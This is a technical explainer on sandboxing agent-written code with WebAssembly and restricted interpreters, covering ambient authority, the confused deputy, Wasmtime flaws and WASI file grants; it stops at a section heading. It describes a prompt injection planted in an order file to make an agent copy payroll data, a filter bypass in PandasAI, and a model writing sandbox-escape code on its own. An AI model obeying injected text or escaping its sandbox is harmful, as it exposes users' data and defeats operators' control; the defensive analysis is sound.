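# Capability-based sandboxes for agent-written code: WebAssembly, RestrictedPython and what they cost

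## Agent-written code and the authority it runs with

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that do something outside the conversation, such as query a database, read a file or send a message. Many agents now use their tools by writing short programs. Agent-written code is code that a language model writes and that runs without human review.

The software that runs an agent-written program also determines what the program can access. A sandbox is an environment that limits this access. In a capability-based sandbox, the program (the guest) starts with no access to files, the network or other processes, and the trusted program that runs the sandbox (the host) gives it each thing it may use. WebAssembly and restricted Python interpreters both work this way. WebAssembly is a portable binary instruction format whose programs reach the outside only through functions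 they import. A restricted Python interpreter guards or omits the parts of Python that touch the outside world.

### Why agents write programs

In the older method, the tool call, the model emits a structured message, usually in JSON, naming a function and its arguments. The surrounding program runs the function and copies the result into the text that the model reads before its next step. Every step therefore requires another pass through the model. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) described an alternative, CodeAct, in which each action is a piece of Python code and the agent receives the program's output or error message. The hosting company Cloudflare later popularised the idea as code mode, in which the model writes one program that calls several tools instead of calling them one at a time.

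*Code Mode*, Cloudflare's announcement (Varda and Pai, 2025), gives two reasons for having agents write code instead of making tool calls. The first is that models have seen an enormous amount of real code in training but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. The second is that when one tool's output feeds the next, a program can pass the value along without sending it through the model. The post gives no measurements, but Pydantic, which develops an interpreter for agent-written code called Monty, has since timed an agent that compares the weather in London and Paris with three tools. Writing a single program instead of making separate tool calls reduced the passes through the model from four to two, the time from 12.2 to 9.1 seconds, and the cost from 1.9 to 1.7 cents. These are a vendor's figures for one example, and Pydantic calls the saving modest.

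Larger tests gave similar results, with exceptions. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, ran three open-weight models on 119 tasks in a mock company with 42 tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for describing tools to agents and connecting them.) Code mode used 70 to 90 percent fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Success rose from 86 to 99 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 36 to 56 percent for Nemotron-3-Nano, while the gain for Gemma-4-26B was too small to tell from chance. But when Rai stopped telling the models what kind of data each tool returns, Nemotron's success in code mode dropped to 16 percent, less than half its rate with ordinary tool calls.

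*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with JSON tool calls across 14 commercial models, using 309 entries from a standard function-calling benchmark. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models. It did especially well on tasks that needed a very large number of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to omit some JSON calls once a task needed about 70 at a time, but made all 100 when it could write a script. Cloudflare still labels its code mode package experimental.

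### The order-report task

A small job is enough to compare the ways of running such code. A shop keeps its orders in a file, `orders.csv`, with one product and one quantity per line. The prices are elsewhere, and the host offers a function, `get_price`, that looks them up. A user asks an agent for the total value of the orders. The agent-written code must read `orders.csv`, look up prices through that one function, and write `report.txt`. A model might produce this:

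```python
total = 0
for line in open("orders.csv"):
    product, quantity = line.strip().split(",")
    total += int(quantity) * get_price(product)
open("report.txt", "w").write(f"Total: {total}\n")
```

### What exec() and a subprocess hand over

The shortest way to run agent-written code from a Python host is `exec()`, a built-in function that executes a string of source code. The string runs inside the host's process, which also holds its passwords and open connections. *Dynamic code*, a documentation page from the programmable camera maker OpenMV, warns that such input can do anything the calling script could do, including deleting every file on the device. Python lets the caller restrict which global names the string can use, but that alone doesn't solve the problem. The documentation of Pylint, a program that checks Python code for common mistakes, includes an example in which code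 run under a restricted set of names still writes a new file and executes it.

It is safer for the host to run the script in a subprocess, which keeps the script out of the host's memory and prevents a crash in the script from harming the host. But the subprocess normally runs under the same user account as the host, and mainstream operating systems attach file permissions to accounts. If the user can read a mailbox and a folder of private keys, so can a script that only needs to add up some orders.

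Both of the larger studies above ran their scripts in this way. Patel and colleagues used a plain shell subprocess. Rai used one with resource limits, which cap things like memory or processor time but don't restrict which files a script can access. This was reasonable for the experiments because the tools were imitations, with no real systems for a script to damage. On a laptop with real credentials, a script run this way could do real harm.

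The underlying problem is that a call such as `open("orders.csv")` names a file without giving any evidence of a right to it. The operating system decides whether to open the file by checking what the user running the program may do. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of who runs it and uses by naming the resource. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone deemed worthy. The order report would therefore run just as well with `"payroll.csv"` in place of `"orders.csv"`.

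### Capabilities and the rules for obtaining them

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Inside a program it takes the concrete form of a handle, such as a file that is already open or a function object. When the host gives a handle to the guest, that is a grant. With handles, the order report looks like this:

```python
def make_report(orders, get_price, report):
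    total = 0
    for line in orders:
        product, quantity = line.strip().split(",")
        total += int(quantity) * get_price(product)
    report.write(f"Total: {total}\n")
```

The host opens `orders.csv` for reading and `report.txt` for writing, then passes the two open files and the price function to the code, which no longer contains the file names.

In standard Python this is only good manners, because the body of `make_report` could still call `open()` or import a module that does. Handles become a security mechanism once the language or runtime closes every other route to the outside. The object-capability model, which goes back to work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in 1966, specifies which routes remain. Code can obtain a reference to something in four ways:

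- Initial conditions: the reference is there when the program starts. The order report starts with two files and a function.
- Parenthood: code that creates an object gets the only reference to it at that moment. If the report builds a table of subtotals, it can use that table.
- Endowment: code that creates an object can equip it with some of its own references. The report could create a helper that parses lines and give it `orders` but not `report`.
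- Introduction: code that holds references to two objects can send one of them to the other. The report could pass `report` to a formatting routine that it already knows.

The guest can obtain references in only these four ways, so the host can compute what it can reach. The host starts from the handles it granted and follows the references outward. If no path leads to the payroll file, the guest cannot use its references to create one. Miller and colleagues use this point to rebut an old belief that capability systems cannot stop rights from spreading. Passing a right requires a reference to the recipient as well as to the thing passed, so a host can prevent the transfer by never connecting the holder to the recipient.

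Unix has long had something close to this. A successful `open()` returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for an entry in a table inside the operating system's kernel. A program cannot edit that table, so it cannot forge an entry. Miller and colleagues rate file descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities. The difference lies in how processes pass them to one another, since ordinary access lists govern the channel. (The Linux feature called "capabilities" is something else. Those are broad flags, one of which allows a process to change the owner of any file on the machine.)

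Under the principle of least privilege, every program should run with the smallest set of rights its task requires. Handles can limit rights to a single run of a single script, which an ordinary user account cannot do. The order-report task needs permission to read `orders.csv`, call `get_price` and write `report.txt`, but not to list directories, use the network or read the clock.

Cloudflare's code mode follows this pattern for tools. According to Varda and Pai, the guest's general network functions throw errors, and the host passes in live objects called bindings, each representing one connected tool server. A call on a binding goes to the supervising program, which adds the access token before forwarding the request, so the guest never holds a key it could leak.

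### The confused deputy

The best-known argument that a handle is more than a tidier permission list comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy's October 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells the story with small changes.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in SYSX. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A user entered (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and debugging output replaced the billing records.

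Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but somebody with proper access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose whose permission it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two choices, and things other than files also needed protecting. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

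He argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, but no way to indicate which authority a given write should use. In this vocabulary, a deputy is a program that acts with authority from more than one source, and a confused deputy is one that somebody has led into using the wrong authority.

With capabilities, the operators would give the compiler a handle to the statistics file, and the user would give it another for debugging output. The user has no right to write to (SYSX)BILL and so has no handle to that file to pass. The UT Austin lecture *The Confused Deputy* recreates the example in Unix, using a launcher that has little authority to open the debugging file and pass the open descriptor to the compiler. If the user asked for the billing file, the launcher would fail to open it, and the compiler would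 never receive a descriptor for it.

Miller and colleagues caution that a program that holds many handles and tries each one until something works can still end up as a confused deputy, because it does not keep track of what each handle is for. Handles let programmers keep those purposes separate, but programmers still have to take care to do so.

An agent is a deputy almost by definition. It has authority from the company that deployed it, takes requests from a user, and reads documents that neither wrote.

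### Three threats

Honest mistakes are the least dramatic threat. In tests by Patel and colleagues, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini often wrote the two characters `\n` where a script needed a real line break, and their accuracy fell 20 to 27 percentage points below their results with JSON calls. Those scripts stopped with a syntax error and did no damage. Mistakes are more harmful in programs that do run, such as a cleanup script that names the wrong directory. Under the three grants of the order-report task, a faulty program can damage `report.txt` and little else. It can also loop forever, which file permissions can't prevent, so a sandbox needs limits on time and memory as well.

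Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model will read, so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a customer might enter a sentence in the product field of an order that tells the agent to copy the payroll file into the report. The agent reads `orders.csv` to learn its format, and the next program it writes may copy the payroll file, even though the code has no bug. The copy succeeds if the program runs with ambient authority, but fails if the program has only the three handles, because none of them refers to the payroll file. The injected text could still make the agent write a false total, because a grant restricts only what the program can access.

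Code mode makes this kind of attack harder to catch by inspection. A gateway can check an ordinary tool call against a fixed schema before allowing it, but in code mode it receives a whole program. *DADL* (2026), a proposal for describing tool libraries to agents, concludes that limits on the kind of access must therefore replace lists of permitted tool names. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) identifies another route for attack, in which one tool's output can go directly into executable code, bypassing the checks that would normally validate a parameter.

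Filtering code for dangerous patterns has a poor record. NVIDIA's security testers found that crafted prompts could get past the code filter of PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python, and run arbitrary commands on the machine (CVE-2024-12366, published in February 2025). The maintainers then added mitigations and an optional container sandbox. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* concludes that developers should treat all model-written code as untrusted and use filters as a supplement to isolation.

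The remaining threat is code written to escape the sandbox. Injected code of the payroll kind tries to use access that the host needlessly left available, whereas an escape gives guest code access that the host did not grant. An escape requires a flaw in the trusted base, which is all the code that must be correct for the sandbox to hold. An attacker may supply code that exploits such a flaw through a prompt injection, or a model may write it on its own while pursuing a task that the sandbox obstructs. The sandbox has to withstand the same program in either case. Careful grants do not help here, because an escape bypasses them. Protection depends on how much code the trusted base contains and how well people have tested it.

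### Where to draw the boundary

A host can enforce its grants at four levels:

- The language: the interpreter blocks or lacks the operations that reach outside.
- The WebAssembly runtime: the guest can call only the functions that the host supplies, including any from WASI, a standard set for files, clocks and the network.
- The kernel: the operating system filters a process's requests or places the process in a container.
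- The hypervisor: a layer beneath the operating system gives the code a virtual machine with its own kernel, or a microVM, a small version built to start quickly.

Pydantic argues that containers and virtual machines work backwards, because they start with a complete system and remove the dangerous parts, while its own interpreter starts with nothing and adds functions one by one. Pydantic is promoting its own product, but the distinction is real. It doesn't correspond exactly to the four levels, because removal can also happen largely inside the language. For example, the benchmark *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) runs agent-written Python with checks that reject forbidden imports, restrictions on file access and system calls, and limits on time, memory and output.

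The levels also differ in what a host can grant directly. A kernel controls access to files, sockets and processes, not to individual functions like `get_price`, so a host that runs the order report in a container has to put the price lookup behind a socket or a pipe. With an interpreter or a WebAssembly runtime, the host can pass `get_price` in as a function.

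## How WebAssembly confines a program

A WebAssembly runtime can give a guest `get_price` and nothing else because the format has no instruction that can access anything outside the guest. A compiler turns source code in Rust, C or a similar language into a module, a file of WebAssembly instructions. The runtime validates the module, compiles it to machine code, connects it to the host and runs it. For a Python script, the module is usually a Python interpreter and the script is its input. Wasmtime, an open-source runtime from the Bytecode Alliance, follows these steps, and its maintainers publish detailed accounts of its design and flaws.

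### From module to running program

In WebAssembly's text format, the outline of an order-report module looks like this:

```wat
(module
  (import "shop" "read_orders"  (func (param i32 i32) (result i32)))
  (import "shop" "get_price"    (func (param i32 i32) (result i32)))
  (import "shop" "write_report" (func (param i32 i32) (result i32)))
  (memory 1 16)
  (func (export "make_report")
    ;; the program's own instructions
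  ))
```

The three imports correspond to the three grants of the order-report task. Each takes two numbers, a position in the guest's memory and a length. To look up a price, the guest writes the product name into its memory and calls `get_price` with the name's position and length. The `memory` line gives the guest one 64 KiB page of memory at the start and lets that memory grow to 16 pages, or 1 MiB.

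The runtime validates the whole module before running any of it. The *Security model* page of one smaller runtime explains that validation establishes that all instruction types fit together and that every index refers to something that exists. A call refers to a function by its number. This module's four functions are numbered 0 to 3, so the runtime would reject it if it contained a call to number 4. A branch can target only a block of code that encloses it, so it cannot jump into the middle of another function. WebAssembly also has no instruction for making system calls, the requests to the operating system's kernel that native programs use to open files and network connections.

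WebAssembly is compiled to machine code, which can do anything the host's process can do. The processor does not enforce WebAssembly's rules, so the compiler has to build them into the code it produces, which makes the compiler part of the trusted base. Wasmtime's default compiler is Cranelift, and a newer one, Winch, is optional. According to Wasmtime's *Security* page, pointers in the source program become offsets into the guest's own memory, so the guest never sees a real address. Return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue after a function ends, go on a call stack that the guest cannot read or write. The guest therefore cannot overwrite a return address, as the classic attack on C programs does.

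At instantiation, the runtime creates the guest's memory and connects each import to a function the host supplies. If the guest imports `get_price` and the host doesn't supply a `get_price` of the right type, instantiation fails. The supplied functions are the references the guest starts with, the "initial conditions" of the object-capability model. A function number works as a handle because the guest cannot make up a number that refers to anything else on the host.

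Some programs choose which function to call while they run, for example through a function pointer in C. In WebAssembly, the guest does this by giving a position in a table of functions. The compiled code checks that the position exists and that the function there has the expected type. If either check fails, the guest traps, meaning that the runtime stops it and returns an error to the host.

### The memory check in numbers

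The guest's memory is a single row of bytes, called linear memory. In an ordinary 32-bit memory, each instruction that reads or writes it combines two numbers: an index that the program computes while running, and an offset fixed in the instruction itself. Each is an unsigned 32-bit number, so the largest address that the guest can ask for is

(2³² − 1) + (2³² − 1) = 2³³ − 2,

which is two bytes less than 8 GiB. Runtimes have to compute this sum without letting it wrap around to a small number. zwasm's *Memory Model*, which documents another small runtime, describes the use of 33-bit arithmetic for this purpose.

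A runtime can enforce the limit by comparing every address with the size of the memory, but programs access memory so often that the comparisons slow them down. On a 64-bit machine, the runtime can have the hardware enforce the limit instead. It reserves 8 GiB of addresses for the guest and makes only the part that the guest's memory occupies accessible. Reserving addresses uses almost no physical memory, and a Linux process on an ordinary x86-64 machine has about 128 TiB of addresses, enough for some 16,000 such reservations.

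Suppose the order report still has its single page of 65,536 bytes. A four-byte read with index 65,000 and offset 400 starts at byte 65,400 and succeeds. With offset 600, it would start at byte 65,600, which is inside the reservation but outside the accessible part. The processor raises a page fault, the runtime catches it, and the guest traps. A faulty program that computes an index of −1 also traps, because −1 read as an unsigned number is 4,294,967,295.

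Runtimes often reserve less than the full 8 GiB. According to a comment in Firefox's source code on Searchfox, the browser reserves 4 GiB plus a guard region, a range of addresses where any access faults. The 4 GiB covers every possible index, and the guard region covers offsets up to its own size. For larger offsets, the compiler has to add a comparison.

Wasmtime also reserves 4 GiB for a guest's memory by default, according to an April 2026 entry in *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime*, stack.watch's list of published vulnerabilities. A 2023 GitHub advisory put the total protected range at up to 6 GB, enough for any index plus an offset of up to about 2 GB. The documentation also describes a 2 GB guard region before the memory. Correctly compiled code never touches this region, but the guard would catch a compiler bug that treated a large positive offset as a negative one.

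Wasmtime falls back on explicit comparisons in several cases. One is a memory that the host has configured as "dynamic", for which the runtime does not rely on page faults. Another is a 64-bit memory, which some programs need to use more than 4 GiB. A runtime cannot reserve every address a 64-bit index could reach, so runtimes that support 64-bit memories check each access in software (Döllerer and Engelke, 2024). A third, according to a comment in Wasmtime's source code, is a memory whose WebAssembly pages are smaller than the machine's pages. The hardware can only protect whole pages, so a few bytes past the end of the guest's memory remain accessible, and the compiled code has to check for accesses to them.

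### Limits on time and memory

Time and memory need limits separate from capabilities, because even a guest with no imports can use the processor.

Amla Labs' *amla-sandbox* is a WebAssembly sandbox for agents that checks each tool call against detailed rules, such as a maximum payment. But according to its documentation, an endless JavaScript loop will hang it, because its step limit counts only the times the guest returns control to the host.

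Fuel is one of two ways Wasmtime can stop a running guest. The host gives the guest an allowance of fuel, and the compiled code subtracts roughly one unit per instruction as it runs. When the fuel runs out, the guest traps or pauses. The same program with the same input stops at the same instruction every time, which helps developers reproduce failures.

Epoch interruption uses a counter that the host increases at intervals, typically from a separate timer thread. The compiled code compares the counter with a deadline whenever it enters a function or repeats a loop. If the host increases the counter every 10 milliseconds and sets the deadline 100 steps ahead, the guest can run for about one second. Checking the deadline takes less work than counting instructions, but the guest will stop at a slightly different place each time.

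Memory needs its own cap. The module in the example declares a maximum of 16 pages, but in agent-written code, a model generates that number. The host can set a lower limit, and requests for memory beyond it fail.

These limits apply to the guest's own instructions and memory, but not to host functions. If `get_price` waits ten minutes for a database, neither fuel nor an epoch deadline will interrupt the wait. The host also uses its own memory on the guest's behalf, for example to keep track of open files. In February 2026 Wasmtime's maintainers reported that guests could exhaust the host's resources in this way. According to the Nixpkgs security tracker, hosts had to upgrade to a patched release to prevent this, and only versions from 42.0.0 on have the relevant settings tuned by default, so hosts on older patched versions may have to adjust them.

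These mechanisms have had flaws too. stack.watch lists a Medium-rated error in counting fuel, published in October 2026, that let a guest run exponentially longer than its allowance. Another entry from that month describes a WASI function that did work for the guest without checking the guest's fuel. A host that runs untrusted scripts should therefore also have a time limit outside the runtime, so that it can kill the whole process.

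### Damage inside the guest

The memory check protects the host from the guest, but does little to protect the guest from its own bugs. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) found that when C or C++ programs with memory bugs run as WebAssembly, several attacks that standard defences now stop in native programs work again, and it demonstrated complete exploits on three platforms. The runtime protects return addresses, but the compiler places arrays and many other variables in linear memory. That memory has no read-only areas, so a write that overruns an array can change even data that the source program declares constant.

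Such a bug can also change which function the program calls. In the example module, `get_price` and `write_report` have the same type, since both take two numbers and return one. If the program calls them through the function table, and an overlong product name overwrites the stored table position, the program could call `write_report` instead of `get_price`. Every check would pass, because the new position exists in the table and the function there has the expected type.

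None of this gives the guest access that the host did not grant. An attacker who completely controls a script gains nothing from it, since the script can already misuse its imports directly. It matters more when the guest is a benign program that processes hostile data, such as a file parser written in C, because an attacker who controls only the data may gain control of everything the parser can do. A host can limit the damage by giving the parser its own instance, with fewer imports than the rest of the program.

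### Leaks through speculative execution

Processors predict which way a branch will go and start running the code on that path before the branch is resolved. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, which a program can detect by timing its later memory accesses. Spectre attacks can use these traces to reveal data that a check should have kept from the program.

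*Swivel* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2021) showed that a WebAssembly guest can exploit speculative execution in two ways. It can speculatively read memory outside its sandbox, or it can train the processor's predictions so that the host, or another guest in the same process, leaks its own secrets. The researchers modified the WebAssembly compiler Lucet to produce code that would resist both attacks.

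Wasmtime's protection is more limited, and its documentation calls it basic. It covers function-table lookups, branches with many possible targets, and memory accesses that use explicit bounds checks. By default, most memory accesses rely on page faults instead, so there is no check whose result the processor could guess. The maintainers describe the wider problem as a subject of continuing research.

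How much this matters depends on what else is in the process. The order report needs no clock, and withholding one makes timing harder, although a guest may find other ways to measure time. Keeping passwords and other users' data out of the process that runs the guest is more dependable.

### Flaws in Wasmtime, 2023 to 2026

A compiler bug can defeat all the rules above, because the machine code then does something that the WebAssembly program could not express. Wasmtime's maintainers treat any departure from the WebAssembly specification as a security issue, so not every advisory describes an escape. For example, a September 2023 GitHub advisory concerns an instruction that could compute a wrong number but left the sandbox intact.

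stack.watch counts four Wasmtime vulnerabilities in 2023, four in 2024, three in 2025 and 62 in 2026 up to mid-November. (The project's own figures imply four for 2025.) Until 2026 only one of these was Critical. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for wasmtime in cargo* shows that most of the others from those years were Low, with causes such as wrong arithmetic, crashes and incomplete handling of Windows device names.

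The change began in April 2026, when Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced 12 advisories at once, 11 of them for bugs the team had found with tools built on language models. One set of agents analysed the code, and the system then tried to reproduce each suspected bug. Six of the 11 bugs were in the two compilers, and three were in the code that passes text between components, which are modules with richer interfaces. The team had tested that code with valid text, but its automated tests had never fed it random invalid text. The team also did not run automated tests continuously on 64-bit ARM processors, where both flaws rated Critical had their main effect.

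At least six flaws since 2023 have had a Critical rating:

| Published | Kind of flaw | Hosts affected | Score out of 10 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Wrong address calculation in Cranelift | x86-64 | 9.9 | 4.0.1, 5.0.1, 6.0.1 |
| April 2026 | Memory access outside the sandbox in Winch | Those using Winch, chiefly on ARM | 9.0 | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| April 2026 | Miscompiled memory access in Cranelift | ARM, with 64-bit memories and Spectre protection off | 9.0 | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
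| October 2026 | Numeric overflow in Cranelift | All processors | 9.9 | 36.0.19, 43.0.0 |
| October 2026 | Wrong jump target in Cranelift | ARM | 9.9 | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 |
| October 2026 | Stack buffer overflow in the runtime | Those running components with asynchronous callbacks | 9.4 | 48.0.4, 49.0.2 |

The October flaws are more worrying than the April ones. The April flaw in Winch affected only hosts that had chosen that compiler, and the one in Cranelift required settings that, according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* advisory, differ from the defaults. The two flaws published in October were in Cranelift, the default compiler, and one of them affected every kind of processor. Hosts on version 43 or later were already safe from that one, but hosts on version 36, which still received security fixes, were not.

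Of the 62 vulnerabilities in 2026, 41 appeared between 22 October and 13 November. These 41 included the three Critical ones, two High ones that concerned file paths, 29 Medium ones and seven Low ones. Most of the Medium ones let a guest crash the host or exhaust its memory, which is a nuisance for a single user's agent but a serious problem for a service that runs many customers' scripts in one process.

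Part of the jump in numbers comes from the tools finding vulnerabilities that had been in Wasmtime's code for a long time, according to the Bytecode Alliance. New features account for another part, since 22 of the 41 affect only version 46.0.0 or later, and version 45.0.0 was not due until 21 May 2026 (Crichton, 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*). A host that runs simple scripts can avoid some of this risk by turning off features it does not need.

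It is harder to say how many flaws remain. The team's three-week search in April found no new security issues after the second week, but it missed the ARM jump flaw, which affected all versions before its fix.

### Proofs and the systems they cover

A mathematical proof can rule out a given kind of bug, but only in the part of the system it describes. For WebAssembly, researchers have proved properties of the language, the compiler's output, whole compilers and the functions that connect a guest to the host.

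In *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, Watt (2018) used a proof assistant, which checks each step of a proof, to show that WebAssembly's type system is sound. This means a valid program keeps to its types when it runs according to the specification. The work also uncovered errors in the draft specification. It does not show that any particular runtime implements the specification correctly.

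VeriWasm, from Johnson and colleagues (2021), checks that compiled x86-64 machine code stays within its memory and jumps only to permitted places, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The researchers proved that the checking method is sound, and the hosting company Fastly deployed the tool. VeriWasm was built for code from Lucet, which the Bytecode Alliance has since retired in favour of Wasmtime.

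*Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the x86-64 code it produces cannot leave the sandbox, so the compiled programs don't need to be checked individually. The proof covers only vWasm.

Neither proof covers host functions, which are not WebAssembly code. WaVe, a runtime also from Johnson and colleagues (2023), comes with a proof that its WASI functions respect the guest's memory limits and the host's rules for files and network connections. WaVe still needs a correct compiler, and its proof does not cover functions that the host adds, such as `get_price`.

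Crocus (VanHattum et al., 2024) provides a narrower kind of proof for Wasmtime. It verifies the lowering rules that Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift, uses to translate its internal instructions into instructions for a particular processor. The first version covered the basic integer operations on 64-bit ARM. It reproduced three known bugs, including one rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and found two new ones.

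Amla Labs claims that Wasmtime "has been formally verified for memory safety", which is wrong for Wasmtime as a whole. The Bytecode Alliance says only that Wasmtime's Cranelift code generator "has been formally verified", and its account of the April flaws narrows this further to the lowering rules. One of the Critical flaws was in a lowering rule that had changed in version 32.0.0, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match. The verification flagged the bug once the team updated the model. The maintainers now plan to run the verification on every change to these rules, but that would still leave out Winch, the text-handling code and the rest of the runtime.

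*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) goes further, proposing WebAssembly as a sandbox for financial agents and arguing that its protected call stack makes control-flow hijacking "mathematically impossible". The call stack does prevent a guest from overwriting return addresses through its own memory, as long as the compiler and runtime are correct. But control flow also depends on calls through the function table, and Lehmann and colleagues showed that an attacker can redirect these calls to another function of the same type. Compilers and runtimes have also not always been correct. One of the Critical flaws published in October 2026 let compiled code jump to the wrong place, and another let a guest overwrite return addresses on the host's stack.

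## How a WebAssembly host grants files, network access and tools

The order-report module imported three functions that the shop had written for it. Ordinary programs expect to open files, read the clock and connect to servers. A host could write its own functions for this too, but few programmers want to rewrite their programs for each host. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, defines standard functions, so a program compiled for WASI can run on any host that supplies them.

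A standard function that opened any path the user can read would bring back ambient authority. WASI's design principles therefore rule out global namespaces at runtime. A guest reaches a resource either through a handle it has received or through a function the host has linked. WASI's three versions, called Preview 1, 2 and 3 (or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), rely on handles and linked functions to different degrees.

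### From Capsicum to WASI

WASI's way of granting files goes back to Capsicum, a Unix security system presented in 2010 and included in FreeBSD since version 9.0. A program under Capsicum starts normally, opens what it needs and then enters a restricted mode, where it no longer has the permissions of the user who ran it. It keeps its open file descriptors and can receive more from other processes. Flags can further restrict each descriptor, for example to reading only.

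CloudABI kept this permission model and built a complete set of system calls around it, leaving out the parts of Unix that depend on ambient authority. CloudABI programs were restricted from the moment they started. CloudABI attracted little interest, and its developers deprecated it in 2020 in favour of WASI, which Wasmtime's documentation calls "directly derived from CloudABI".

WASI mainly took over CloudABI's treatment of directories, in which a program needs a handle to a directory before it can open anything inside. According to Wasmtime's documentation, this lets someone give an untrusted program one directory at launch without changing any file system permissions.

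### Preview 1: directories opened in advance

In Preview 1, the host opens one or more directories, called preopened directories, before the guest starts and gives each a name for the guest to use. If the host opens `/srv/job-17/in` and names it `/in`, the guest receives it as descriptor 3, because 0, 1 and 2 are standard input, output and error. To open a file, the guest calls `path_open` with a directory's descriptor and a path relative to that directory.

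Most source code still opens files by path, as in `open("/in/orders.csv")`. *Preopens*, a documentation page for a small WebAssembly runtime, describes how the C library translates these calls. When the program starts, the library gets the name of each preopened directory from the host and maps each name to a descriptor number. If `/in` is descriptor 3, the library turns the call into a request for `orders.csv` relative to descriptor 3, so the host never receives an absolute path.

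This translation happens inside the guest, so it has no security value. Hostile code can skip the library and call `path_open` itself with any number and any path, so the host has to check both.

A host that preopens nothing gives the guest no file system. An Erlang implementation of WASI documented on the package repository Hex returns one error when a grant is missing and another when the operating system refuses access. An agent could use this to decide whether to ask for another grant or report that the operating system denied access to the file.

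WASI Preview 1 has no function for opening a network connection, so the guest can only use sockets that the host opened for it. It also uses one type of handle for both files and directories, which is described as a design mistake in Wasmtime's *wasi-common*. Previews 2 and 3 still use a single `descriptor` type for both. Inspecting a Preview 1 binary shows only that it may call `path_open`. The host determines which directories that call can reach when it starts the program.

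### Why a guest cannot forge a handle

Descriptor 3 is an ordinary integer, and nothing stops the guest from passing 4 or 4,000 instead. WASI protects these numbers as Unix protects file descriptors, through a table that the program cannot edit. A design document reproduced as Rust Digger's *WASI capabilities* accepts that a guest can make up a number, but not an entry in the table, which the host keeps in its own memory:

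| Number | Entry in the host's table |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | Standard input, output and error messages |
| 3 | `/srv/job-17/in`, read-only |
| 4 | `/srv/job-17/out`, read-write |

If the guest passes 5, the host finds no entry and returns an error.

All parts of one guest share the same table. If the order report includes a library for parsing CSV files, that library can write to descriptor 4 just as the main program can. Components, introduced in Preview 2, improve on this because each running component has its own table. The number 4 in one component does not refer to the same file in another, and a component can use another component's file only if it is passed the handle.

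### Paths that lead outside a directory

A directory handle alone does not confine a guest. On ordinary Unix, a program that opens `../payroll.csv` relative to a directory gets the file in the parent directory. The runtime has to prevent this and also deal with symbolic links, small files that redirect a lookup to another path.

The reliable method is to follow the path one part at a time. The runtime opens each directory relative to the last one and remembers how it got there. At `..` it goes back to the directory it remembers, and if it is already at the preopened directory, it refuses. When it meets a symbolic link, it reads the link's text and continues from there under the same rules. For a guest that holds `/srv/job-17/in`, the results are:

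| Path the guest asks for | Result |
|---|---|
| `2026/../orders.csv` | Opens `orders.csv` |
| `../payroll.csv` | Error |
| `latest.csv`, a link to `2026/orders.csv` | Opens the linked file |
| `pay.csv`, a link to `../payroll.csv` | Error |
| `pay.csv`, a link to `/srv/payroll.csv` | Error |

Recent Linux kernels can apply these rules in a single call. A runtime that instead checks the whole path as text and then opens it is vulnerable, because another process may change a directory or link between the two steps.

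Guyoung Studio's post *BoxAgnts Tool System (2)* gives a different reason why links are harmless in its agent software, which runs tools in Wasmtime. It says the host fixes what the guest can see by opening each directory with a flag that refuses symbolic links. But that flag affects only the opening of the directory itself, and the runtime protects every later lookup as it walks the path. The post also says that replacing a directory's contents cannot widen the guest's view. The guest does stay confined to the directory, but any file later put there becomes available to it.

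Hard links remain an exception. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so there is no redirection for the runtime to detect. If `in` contains a hard link to the payroll file, the guest can read that file.

Some WebAssembly runtimes have had flaws in how they restrict file access. In December 2023, Wasmer 4.2.4 fixed a High-rated flaw that gave guests access to files outside their sandbox. Other examples are the two High-rated path flaws in Wasmtime from autumn 2026.

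When a host's grants overlap, the same path can lead to different files depending on how a program opens it, as the GitHub issue *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence* shows. Suppose a host names one directory `/` and another `/lib`, and the first also contains a folder called `lib`. Opening `/lib/marker.txt` gives the file in the second directory, but opening `/` and then `lib/marker.txt` relative to it gives the file in the first. C++ programs behaved this way under Previews 1 and 2, and so did a Rust program under Preview 2.

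A program that checks a file by one route and uses it by the other may approve one file and act on another. This is not a sandbox escape, because the host granted both directories. Hosts can avoid the problem by giving their directories names that do not nest.

### Preview 2: access declared as typed imports

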